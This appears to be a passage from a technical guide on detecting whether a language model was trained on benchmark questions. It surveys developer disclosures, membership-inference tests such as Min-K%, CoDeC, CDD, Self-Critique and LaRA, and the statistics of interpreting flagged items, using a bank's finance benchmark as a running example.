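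One solution is to start from a model whose training data is public. Outsiders could find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data only because its developers had published that data. NVIDIA is also releasing pre-training and post-training datasets with Nemotron 3.5, so a bank that builds on it could search them for its own finance questions, which were not among NVIDIA's 30 benchmarks. A complete search would also have to cover the training data of two other models. Nemotron 3.5 Super started from the weights of an earlier model and then learned to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one, either of which could have been trained on the questions.

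Public collections can also help with models whose training data are secret. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released infini-gram, a search engine that counts exact occurrences of a phrase in open collections of trillions of tokens. If the bank finds its benchmark on an ordinary web page in one of these collections, a secret collection from the same period probably contains that page too. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because the search misses paraphrases and the secret collection may include books, licensed data or synthetic problems that no public collection has.

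### What developers disclose

Without the base model's training data, the bank has to rely on what the developer reports. The most useful disclosures list the datasets searched, the benchmarks checked, the search method and the number of matching questions. NVIDIA reports all of this for its post-training data.

Anthropic's reports on its closed models contain less detail. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has no section on decontamination. Its description of the training data mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents, but not searching for benchmark questions. It does discuss contamination for some individual tests, including ArXivMath, whose 49 problems come from research abstracts posted in June 2026. The model's training data also run to June 2026, so they may include some of those abstracts. Anthropic reports a score of 91.33%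 without tools and says it has not checked for this overlap.

The same card describes more thorough precautions against leaks during a test. For Humanity's Last Exam with web search, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the benchmark, had another model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if it came from such a source.

An earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, covered the training data more fully. *Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of the card, reports that Anthropic removed benchmark material from the training data. For images it used perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when a picture is resized or recompressed. The summary adds that some leakage was inevitable, because public benchmarks draw on open-source code, research papers and university exams that circulate widely. *Section 6*, from the same set of notes, reports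 that Anthropic left out the model's score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because of unresolved concerns about contamination.

Even a developer's statement about its own data can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first said that the model had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. On November 24, 2025, Anthropic corrected this to say that the training data had mixed the public training and test sets. It also replaced a chart of public test set scores with scores on a semi-private set, which it had not used for training.

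## Testing a model for exposure without its training data

The bank can test its base model even without the pre-training data. A membership test uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given text was in its training data. When these tests work, it is because a model tends to predict text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't, and can sometimes repeat it.

There are four main families of test. Three need the probability the model gives to each token of a text the tester supplies. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get these probabilities, but companies that sell access to closed models often withhold them. The fourth family tests recall and needs only the model's written answers.

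### Surprising words

The simplest test averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in a text. Researchers usually report this average as perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. But a predictable text can have low perplexity even if the model has never trained on it.

Min-K% looks only at the most surprising tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed it on the hypothesis that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, while text from the training data contains fewer. The score of a text *x* is

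Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and *E* is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20. In a ten-token sentence, the score therefore depends on two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.9, and if training has raised them to 0.10 and 0.20, it is −2.0. The tester treats texts above some threshold as seen. The right threshold varies with the model and the kind of text, so choosing it takes some examples whose status the tester already knows.

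Researchers grade such tests by AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a random exposed item above a random unexposed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Shi and colleagues planted 200 items from each of four benchmarks in 27 million tokens of ordinary text and trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture. Min-K% reached an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for plain perplexity. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a tenth of the original rate, the AUROC for one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64. Outside testers seldom know such details of a model's training.

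### The published order

The order of the questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary. If the creators of the bank's benchmark shuffled its 500 questions before publishing them, any other order was equally likely, a property statisticians call exchangeability. A model that never trained on the file should then be no more likely to assign a high probability to the published order than to any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) builds a test on this property.

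The tester joins the questions into one long text in the published order and records its log-probability, then does the same for *m* random orders. The result is

p = (random orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1).

This p-value is the probability that a model that never trained on the file would show this strong a preference for the published order. If none of 99 random orders scores higher than the published one, the p-value is 0.01.

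A p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a cheaper version. It cuts the file into consecutive blocks and shuffles the questions only within each block. For block *i*,

sᵢ = log-probability in the published order − average log-probability over the shuffled orders.

A standard t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero by more than chance would explain.

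Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets to see how many copies of a set must be in the training data for their test to detect it. The version of the test that needs less computation detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. They also tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of exposure. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, was borderline given the number of comparisons.

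The test's false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if the published order was arbitrary. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of MMLU's files because the test flagged them for models that could not have trained on MMLU. The test also can't detect exposure unless the model read the questions in sequence. If the bank's engineers scattered 20 benchmark questions among 20,000 tuning examples, the model could memorize every answer without learning anything about the order.

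### An example from the same benchmark

NVIDIA supplemented its search of the Nemotron data with CoDeC, a test that some of its own researchers developed. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe four steps:

1. Measure the average log-probability of an item's tokens when the model reads the item alone.
2. Put one or more other items from the same benchmark in front of it and measure again.
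3. Subtract the first figure from the second to get the change, Δ.
4. Repeat this for every item and compute the score: items with Δ below zero ÷ all items.

An example from an unfamiliar benchmark shows the model the format and vocabulary, which makes the next item easier to predict. A model that has trained on the benchmark gains little from the example, and the example may even disrupt its recall of the memorized text. The score is the percentage of questions on which adding an example lowers the model's confidence, so a drop on 430 of the bank's 500 questions gives 86%. Zawalski and colleagues treat any score above 80% as a warning sign. Most datasets that a model has not seen score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so the researchers also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark.

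In a test on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. Each case was a whole dataset, and the unseen datasets came from different sources than the training data, so a method that only detected familiar kinds of text could also have done well.

CoDeC seems to respond to familiarity with a benchmark. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, the score also rose steeply for MMLU questions they had left out. They regard this as useful, since a model can gain points by learning a benchmark's style without knowing more about its subject. But a high score doesn't show whether the model was trained on a leaked test or only on the official training questions.

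In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested CoDeC on four parts of the Pile, a public text collection. They compared texts that the Pythia models had trained on with texts from the same sources that the Pile's creators had held out. CoDeC flagged both sets as training data for all four parts and all four model sizes, so half of its 32 verdicts were wrong.

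### Recall and recognition

A tester who can't see the model's probabilities can give it the first half of a question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. If the wording is long and unusual, an exact match is strong evidence that the model saw the question in training. Failing to complete it does little to rule out exposure, because models rarely memorize a text verbatim unless it appears several times in their training data.

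Recognizing a text is easier than reciting it. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu give the model a multiple-choice question whose options are the original item, three copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these". They assume that a model picks out the original wording only if it has memorized the item.

Models also favour some answer positions over others. The quiz therefore starts with a round in which every version is altered, to find the positions that the model rarely chooses. In later rounds the original goes into those positions. The lower estimate of exposure is

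κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often the model chooses a position when the original is there, and pₑ is how often it chooses the same position when it isn't. If these are 40% and 10%, κ is 33%. The correction deals with position but not with style. GPT-4's synonyms may read less naturally than the words they replace, and a model could prefer the original for that reason alone.

Another approach looks for answers that hardly vary. Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD) takes the model's most probable answer to a question and 50 randomly sampled ones, and computes

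peakedness = sampled answers within a small edit distance of the most probable one ÷ 50.

The edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. CDD assumes that a memorized answer comes out nearly the same every time.

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, put one, five or ten copies of test items into the fine-tuning data of small models. Some of the models used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. CDD beat chance in only 7 of 27 conditions, compared with 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-K%. These are the accuracies for a model with 410 million parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where guessing gives 50%:

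| Fine-tuning method | Copies of each item | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, about 0.2% of weights | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| LoRA, about 0.2% of weights | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| LoRA, about 6% of weights | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| LoRA, about 6% of weights | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| All weights | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All weights | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

With the smallest LoRA setting, the model learned from the leaked items but still gave varied answers, so CDD could not detect the leak. The original work on CDD reported better results with seven-billion-parameter models, and larger models do memorize more. But a bank on a small budget might well use LoRA, and a clean CDD result would then be very weak evidence that the model had not seen the test items.

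### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used a more persistent form of recall test when it investigated SWE-bench Verified. For each task, it had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task's identifier and description, the original fix and the hidden tests. Over 15 turns, it tried different ways to elicit details of the task, and it could write the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new, task-specific information the reply revealed, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to confirm that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

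All three models reproduced original repairs or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini received little more than the identifier of a Django task and produced the description and the repair, including a new pattern for checking usernames and the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of another task description and produced the exact condition that the repair had added.

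The Claude example is weaker evidence. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the repair consisted of deleting those lines. They were part of the old code, which any model receives when it attempts the task. Claude may have memorized the library without seeing the repair.

OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks with strong leakage, so we can't tell from the probe how much of the benchmark the models had memorized. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete repair.

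OpenAI first suspected exposure when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django's release notes list it under version 4.1. An equally skilled programmer who had never read the notes would probably have failed the tests by choosing another name or leaving the parameter out.

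This kind of faulty test favors models that have been exposed to the published repair. A capable model may not need to remember the repair to pass a fair task, but it could pass this one almost only by remembering it. If all 31 tasks belong to the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, they account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. However, OpenAI describes only this task in detail, so some of the 31 passes may have been lucky guesses.

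### How the tests do on fair comparisons

A test for exposure can look better than it is if the seen and unseen texts differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues also tried Min-K% on Wikipedia articles about events, using seen articles from before 2017 and unseen ones from 2023 or later. Min-K% reached an average AUROC of 0.72, but a program could sort many of these articles by the dates they mention. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent findings that "blind" methods, which never query the model, can far outperform published tests on comparisons with such flaws. The paper's own benchmark avoids the problem by comparing texts the model was trained on before and after a fixed point in its training, and testing the version of the model from that point.

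*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024; NAACL 2025) reviews 50 papers and identifies eight assumptions behind the tests. Six of them can fail, including the assumptions that seen text has a higher probability and that models recite what they have seen. In the review's experiments, the seen and unseen texts came from the same datasets. Every method stayed close to an AUROC of 0.5 on pre-training data. Results on fine-tuning data varied widely; for one medical model, perplexity scored 0.99 on one of its training datasets and 0.59 on another. Fu and colleagues suggest that pre-training leaves fainter traces because its datasets and batches are much larger.

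More recent tests have not solved the problem. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 of them on the open OLMo 2 models, and the best had an AUROC of 0.68. Curated mathematical data were much easier to detect than other kinds, which may help with mathematics benchmarks. But when the seen and unseen texts came from different distributions, the AUROC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

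### What a flagged question is worth

Suppose 6% of the bank's 500 questions were in the model's training data, about the share of benchmark questions that NVIDIA matched in its own post-training data. The bank uses a test that flags 60% of exposed questions and 20% of the others. Of the 30 exposed questions, it flags 18. Of the 470 unexposed ones, it flags 94. The share of flagged questions that were really exposed is

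18 / (18 + 94) ≈ 16%.

About five out of six flags are false alarms, because unexposed questions are much more common than exposed ones. Deleting all 112 flagged questions would leave 388, of which 12, or about 3%, are still exposed. This would halve the share of exposed questions but also remove 94 unexposed ones.

This hypothetical test is better than the ones in *OLMo-Detect*. Its AUROC is about 0.78 if the scores of exposed and unexposed questions follow bell curves of equal width. A test with an AUROC of 0.68 and the same false-alarm rate would catch only about 43% of exposed questions, and only 12% of its flags would be correct.

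A stricter threshold does not solve the problem either. Lowering the better test's false-alarm rate from 20% to 1% would cut the share of exposed questions it catches from 60% to about 11%. The bank would get about eight flags, three of them correct.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees*, take a different approach and limit the share of exposed items among those that the tester keeps. Their method, FTD, starts by presuming every item exposed. Its p-value for an item is the share of known training texts that look at least as unfamiliar to the model, and FTD combines such p-values from several tests. It then sorts the *n* items from the lowest p-value to the highest and finds the largest *j* for which

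p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ jα/n.

FTD keeps the first *j* items and discards the rest. The expected share of exposed items among those kept is at most α. On three text collections, 8% to 10% of the items FTD kept were exposed, compared with 13% to 29% for single tests. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on half of each of several benchmarks and compared them with other models. On two of the benchmarks, filtering with FTD restored the correct ranking in three of four cases and nearly did so in the fourth.

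But the individual tests did surprisingly well in these experiments. On the Wikipedia articles, filtering by perplexity alone kept 98% of the unseen items for one Pythia model, and only 14% of what it kept was exposed. That implies an AUROC above 0.9, but Shi, Ajith and colleagues had measured 0.61 for perplexity with the same model and articles. Exposure must have been easier to detect in Zhang and colleagues' setup.

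The guarantee also depends on having known training texts that resemble the exposed benchmark questions. The bank could take some from its tuning data, but those would not show how the model responds to a question that appeared once in pre-training. The guarantee is also useful only if α is smaller than the share of questions exposed at the start. With 6% exposed, the bank could meet a 10% limit by keeping all 500 questions.

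### Why verdicts on whole benchmarks are safer

Evidence too weak to judge one question can be strong when added up over hundreds. Suppose 150 of the 500 questions had been exposed. The bank's test would flag about 90 of them and 70 of the other 350, so 44% of the flags would be wrong. But on a clean benchmark the test would flag about 100 questions, give or take nine, so 160 flags would leave little doubt that some exposure had occurred.

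Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how much exposure a test can detect in this way. They define its efficacy as

e = |average score on exposed items − average score on clean items| / standard deviation on clean items.

If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the bank's test has e = (0.6 − 0.2) / √(0.2 × 0.8) = 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting an exposed share α, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the bank needs roughly

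m = (2.486 / (α × e))²

questions. For α = 6%, that is about 1,700. With 500 questions, the smallest share the bank could reliably detect is about 11%. A negative result would therefore be quite compatible with 30 exposed questions.

The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found that efficacy measured on one set of items predicted fairly well how the chance of detection would change on others. But the formula gave small sample sizes, which proved unreliable in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. Simulating the whole test in advance worked better. If exposure left no trace that the test can measure, no sample size will be large enough to detect it.

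These calculations assume that the bank knows the false-alarm rate for questions like its own. If the true rate were 32% instead of 20%, a clean benchmark would also produce 160 flags. To measure the rate, the bank needs questions that the model can't have seen but that otherwise resemble the benchmark.

Dataset inference builds this comparison into the test. It combines several weak scores, such as perplexity and Min-K%, and checks whether they indicate more familiarity with the suspect questions than with a set known to be unseen. Zarzecki and colleagues found that it gave 28 correct verdicts out of 32 on the same parts of the Pile where CoDeC gave 16. But when the two sets differed in style or difficulty, that difference often led to a false verdict of exposure. A variant that generates its own unseen texts had too little data at the size of a typical benchmark. Across the study's three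 methods and 25 models, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

The creators of a new benchmark can make such tests far more reliable by writing twice as many questions as they need, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. The two halves would differ only by chance, so if a model predicts the published questions consistently better than the private ones, it has probably trained on them. The creators of the bank's benchmark may not have kept any questions back. If the bank writes its own questions for comparison, the test could give a false alarm when their wording is less predictable than the benchmark's.

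## Why exposure is harder to detect after reinforcement learning

The open-weight model that the bank downloaded may already have been through reinforcement learning, and the prompts the developer used for it may have included benchmark questions. Perplexity, Min-K% and CoDeC are poorly suited to detecting this because they depend on the probability that the model assigns to a text. A model can go through many rounds of reinforcement learning on a question without getting better at predicting the question or its published solution.

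### What training makes more probable

Take the question about $1,000 in savings at 4% interest, and suppose it comes with a worked solution *y*. SFT adjusts the model's weights to raise

log p(y | question) = Σ log p(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Every update makes the words of this solution more probable. Pre-training makes the question more probable as well, because it trains the model to predict the whole page. A tester who later measures the probability of *y* is measuring the quantity that training raised.

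In RLVR the model writes its own solutions, say eight of them, and a program compares each final answer with $1,081.60. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO then gives each solution an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. The published solution affects the update only through its final answer. If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question.

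In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RLVR on the same model and problems. They took 128 MATH-500 problems that Qwen2-7B solved on some attempts but not others. They trained one copy of the model on 64 of these with SFT and another copy on the same 64 with RLVR, for two passes each. They then tried to identify the 64 training problems from the loss on the published solutions, which is low when the model predicts them well. The AUROC was 0.49 before training, 0.91 after SFT and 0.49 after RLVR. Min-K% gave almost the same results.

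Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the training prompts from 55% to 72%, and 59 of the 64 problems contributed to at least one update. The loss on the published solutions rose by 0.56, which means the model became worse at predicting them. But the loss rose equally for the 64 problems that the model had not trained on, so the test had no difference to detect, even though accuracy on the two groups had diverged.

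Two passes are not many, but longer training doesn't seem to make exposure much easier to detect. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters for up to 60 passes. The loss on the published solutions still gave an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.58.

Reinforcement learning can leave signs of exposure in these probabilities if the reward depends on the reference text. Dai and colleagues tested methods that reward a model for reconstructing a given solution, which affected exposed and unexposed problems differently. An ordinary RLVR reward, by contrast, depends only on the final answer.

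### Self-Critique

A tester may be able to detect exposure from the model's own solutions even when the published solution provides no evidence. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike during RLVR. At the end of one training run, the answers fell into at most two groups of similar solutions for 45% of the training prompts, compared with 22% of unseen prompts. Answers to unseen prompts also become more alike, but to a lesser extent, so a test has to detect a difference in degree.

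Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, propose a test called Self-Critique. They reason that if training has rewarded a model for one line of reasoning on a question, the model will tend to stay on it even when someone asks for another. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model the question and have it answer greedily, always choosing the most probable next token.
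2. Record the entropy at each token, Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v), where the sum covers every token *v* that could come next. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.
3. Show the model the question again with its first answer, ask for a solution that takes a different path, and record the entropies of the second answer in the same way.
4. Compare the two lists of entropies, E₁ and E₂, after adding zeros to the shorter one:

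score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (length of the shorter answer / length of the longer answer).

A high score suggests exposure. Suppose the first answer to the savings question has four tokens, with entropies (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). If the second answer has five tokens with entropies (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0, 0), the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 0.96 × 4/5 = 0.77. If the second answer instead has eight tokens with entropies (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0), the cosine is 0.36 and the score is 0.36 × 4/8 = 0.18.

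The formula also has a weakness: it compares tokens by position, the first with the first and the second with the second. If the five-token answer in the toy example had started with one extra token and dropped its last, its entropies would be (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), and the score would fall from 0.77 to zero although the reasoning is the same. The effect should be less drastic in real answers, which run to hundreds of tokens, but a different opening phrase could still lower the score.

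The test needs the first answer. When Tao and colleagues left that answer out and only asked for an unconventional solution, the test did little better than guessing. The test also needs the model's token probabilities, but only for the few most likely tokens at each step.

### How well it works

To test the method, Tao and colleagues built RL-MIA, a set of experiments in which they knew which questions the model had trained on. They added 15 of the 30 problems from each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to a collection of about 46,000 mathematics problems and left out the rest. AIME 2024 might already have been in the models' pre-training data, so they also used two kinds of artificial logic problem. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver must work out who is lying, and in SAT problems, whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They put 50 problems of each kind in the training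 data and left out another 50. The exposed problems appeared two or three times in training.

These AUROC figures are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Recall measures how putting unrelated text before an answer changes the answer's log-probability. Entropy-Noise, which Tao and colleagues also devised, adds unrelated text in the same way but measures entropy.

| Test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves | SAT |
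|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| CDD | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Recall | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Entropy-Noise | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Thirty problems are very few for such a comparison. With 15 exposed and 15 unexposed problems, the AUROC of a test that only guesses has a standard error of

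√((15 + 15 + 1) / (12 × 15 × 15)) ≈ 0.11,

so it would land anywhere between 0.29 and 0.71 on 95% of such sets. Either 0.72 alone would be barely distinguishable from luck. The consistency is more persuasive, since Self-Critique also scored between 0.61 and 0.67 on all four sets with a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct.

Self-Critique performed worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it. They trained the same two models as Tao and colleagues on the same two kinds of logic problem, but Self-Critique scored between 0.43 and 0.54, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 in Tao and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which may have removed some of the reasoning that the method needs. Across eight models, Self-Critique averaged 0.51 in their tests.

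Zhang and colleagues' own test, Min-kNN Distance, did better on those eight models, averaging 0.70. It samples 32 answers to a question, finds the edit distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour, and averages the ten smallest distances. A low average suggests exposure. The test needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on closed models.

Some of that success may come from the choice of questions. Four of the eight models were public, and for these the exposed questions came from the models' training sets and the unexposed ones from other sources, including AIME. Even perplexity averaged 0.67 on the public models, but it averaged only 0.53 on the four that Zhang and colleagues had trained themselves, where the exposed and unexposed questions were better matched. Min-kNN Distance's average of 0.68 on those four is therefore more trustworthy than its average on the public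 models.

### LaRA

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations rather than its output. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. LaRA averages these lists over a question's tokens to get one list per layer, then examines how each layer's list changes when the question changes.

For the savings question, a second language model would write similar questions with other sums and rates. It would then blank out one key fact in each, such as the interest rate, and paraphrase the incomplete versions. Let Δ₀ be the change in a layer's representation when the fact is removed from the original question, and let Δᵢ be the change for similar question *i*. LaRA computes three measures at each layer.

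Representation shift magnitude compares the sizes of these changes:

(|Δ₀| − average |Δᵢ|) / standard deviation of |Δᵢ|.

A high value means that losing the fact affects how the model handles the original question more than how it handles similar ones, as might happen if the model had memorized the original.

Directional collapse is the cosine between Δ₀ and the average of the Δᵢ. It is high when the original question's representation moves in the same direction as the average for the similar questions.

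The representation stability index uses the paraphrases. If *R* is the average distance of a question's paraphrases from their common centre, the index is

(R₀ − average Rᵢ) / standard deviation of Rᵢ.

Despite the name, a low value means greater stability, and LaRA counts it as a sign of exposure. The final score compares all three measures with their usual values on questions known to be unseen, then averages the results over the layers. A tester therefore needs the model's internal representations and some clean questions. The bank could run LaRA on an open-weight model, but outsiders can't run it on a model they reach only through a company's interface.

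Gwak and colleagues tested three public models of about seven billion parameters, with 30 problems from each model's reinforcement learning data and 30 from AIME 2026. These are the AUROC figures:

| Model | Perplexity | Self-Critique | LaRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| LIMR | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The two groups of problems were not equally hard. Before reinforcement learning, the model from which Eurus-2 derives solved eight of the 30 exposed problems and one of the 30 AIME 2026 problems when given five attempts. Some of the figures may therefore reflect this difference in difficulty.

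Gwak and colleagues addressed this by training Eurus-2 and LIMR further on the logic problems from RL-MIA, where both groups come from the same source. LaRA scored between 0.62 and 0.72 on Eurus-2 and between 0.78 and 0.82 on LIMR. These results are much better evidence that LaRA detects exposure, but it isn't clear why it works so well on LIMR. High directional collapse counts as a sign of exposure in the score, yet the paper's layer-by-layer analysis of LIMR shows lower values for exposed problems at every depth.

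### Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint

A tester who has the model from just before reinforcement learning can look for what changed. Liu and colleagues sample eight answers to each question from both versions, then compare how often each version is right and how differently the two rate the newer version's answers. A small classifier, trained on questions whose exposure status the tester already knows, combines these signals. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across the four combinations of model and algorithm they tested.

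The results depended on whether the model had anything to learn from a question. The AUROC was 0.49 to 0.55, about the same as guessing, for questions that both versions always answered correctly, 0.53 to 0.69 for questions that both always failed, and 0.77 to 0.94 for the rest. This fits the GRPO formula, which produces no advantage when every answer to a question earns the same reward. The method also raised false alarms on easy questions that the model had improved on without training on them.

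### From verifiable rewards to human feedback

Most of these experiments used RLVR on mathematics or logic, with models of eight billion parameters or fewer. The largest models tested were two public ones with 32 billion parameters, on which Min-kNN Distance scored 0.72 and 0.76. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands well how reinforcement learning narrows the answers of much larger models.

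The argument about objectives also applies to RLHF with a learned reward model. The language model still writes its own answers and the reward model scores each one, so no update fits the language model to a reference answer. But the reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so training on a question can keep changing the language model even when it already answers that question well. The answers also have no single correct result to converge on. The language model might instead converge on a style that it uses for every prompt, seen or unseen, which would make exposure harder to detect with a test based on convergence.

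Tao and colleagues ran one direct test, applying Self-Critique to versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. Its AUROC was 0.62 on the model trained by reinforcement learning with a learned reward model (PPO) and 0.62 on the one trained with DPO. Recall scored 0.58 on both. The paper gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error for this test, so Self-Critique's lead over Recall could be noise. The preferences in UltraFeedback also came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

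RLHF usually starts with SFT, which trains the model to reproduce specific texts. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that the model was much less likely to memorize data used only for the reward model or reinforcement learning than data used for direct fine-tuning. It also found that most examples memorized during SFT stayed memorized after the later stages. Yet according to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, reinforcement learning after contaminated SFT weakens most standard detectors.

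DPO is closer to SFT in this respect, because it works directly on the text of the preferred and rejected answers. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argues from theory that DPO overfits its preference data more than PPO does. The code-completion study found that a related method made a model more likely to repeat its training data than RLHF did. A tester who has a preference pair and the model from before DPO can compute a score that Liu and colleagues describe:

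p_new(preferred) / p_old(preferred) − p_new(rejected) / p_old(rejected).

A high value means that training favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one, as DPO does for the pairs it trains on.

### What a negative result shows

Suppose the bank runs a test with an AUROC of 0.70 on its downloaded model and finds nothing suspicious. Like the tests for pre-training data, this test provides little evidence about any single question. Even if the bank adds up the scores of all 500 questions, the formula of Shihab and colleagues implies that the test could reliably detect exposure only if at least about 15% of the benchmark was affected. A perplexity test whose AUROC stays at 0.49 after RLVR would not detect exposure with any number of questions. A clean perplexity result after RLVR is therefore evidence about pre-training and SFT at most, and weaker evidence than it would have been before.

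Questions that the model always answered correctly during training are the hardest to detect, but they may also matter least, because training on a question that produced no advantage can hardly have raised the score. This gives the bank little reassurance, however, because the model may have been recalling those answers from pre-training.

Exposure in pre-training can also hide later exposure. The test questions of GSM8K were probably in many models' pre-training data. Tao and colleagues added half of them to a small model's reinforcement learning data. Self-Critique scored 0.59 at detecting the added questions across the whole set. It scored 0.88 on the tenth of the questions with the weakest signs of earlier exposure, and 0.54 on a random tenth.

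If Self-Critique or LaRA has worked on a similar model, a negative result therefore makes it less likely that reinforcement learning on the benchmark substantially changed the model's answers. The model could still have seen the questions before.

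## How much exposure changes the score

Suppose a search finds 30 of the bank's 500 questions in its model's training data. As before, score inflation is the exposed share of the benchmark (*f*, here 6%) times the accuracy that exposure adds on those questions.

If the model answers 95% of the exposed questions correctly and would otherwise have answered 70% correctly, exposure inflates its score by 0.06 × 25 = 1.5 points, or seven or eight questions. Even a perfect score on the exposed questions would add only 1.8 points. With a 25-point advantage on exposed questions, 16% of the benchmark would have to be exposed to account for the bank's whole four-point gain.

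The bank is comparing two versions of one model, so any inflation they share cancels out. If exposure in pre-training raised accuracy on the 30 questions by 10 points for the untuned version and 25 points for the tuned version, inflation accounts for 0.06 × (25 − 10) = 0.9 points of the gain.

### Why unexposed questions are a poor baseline

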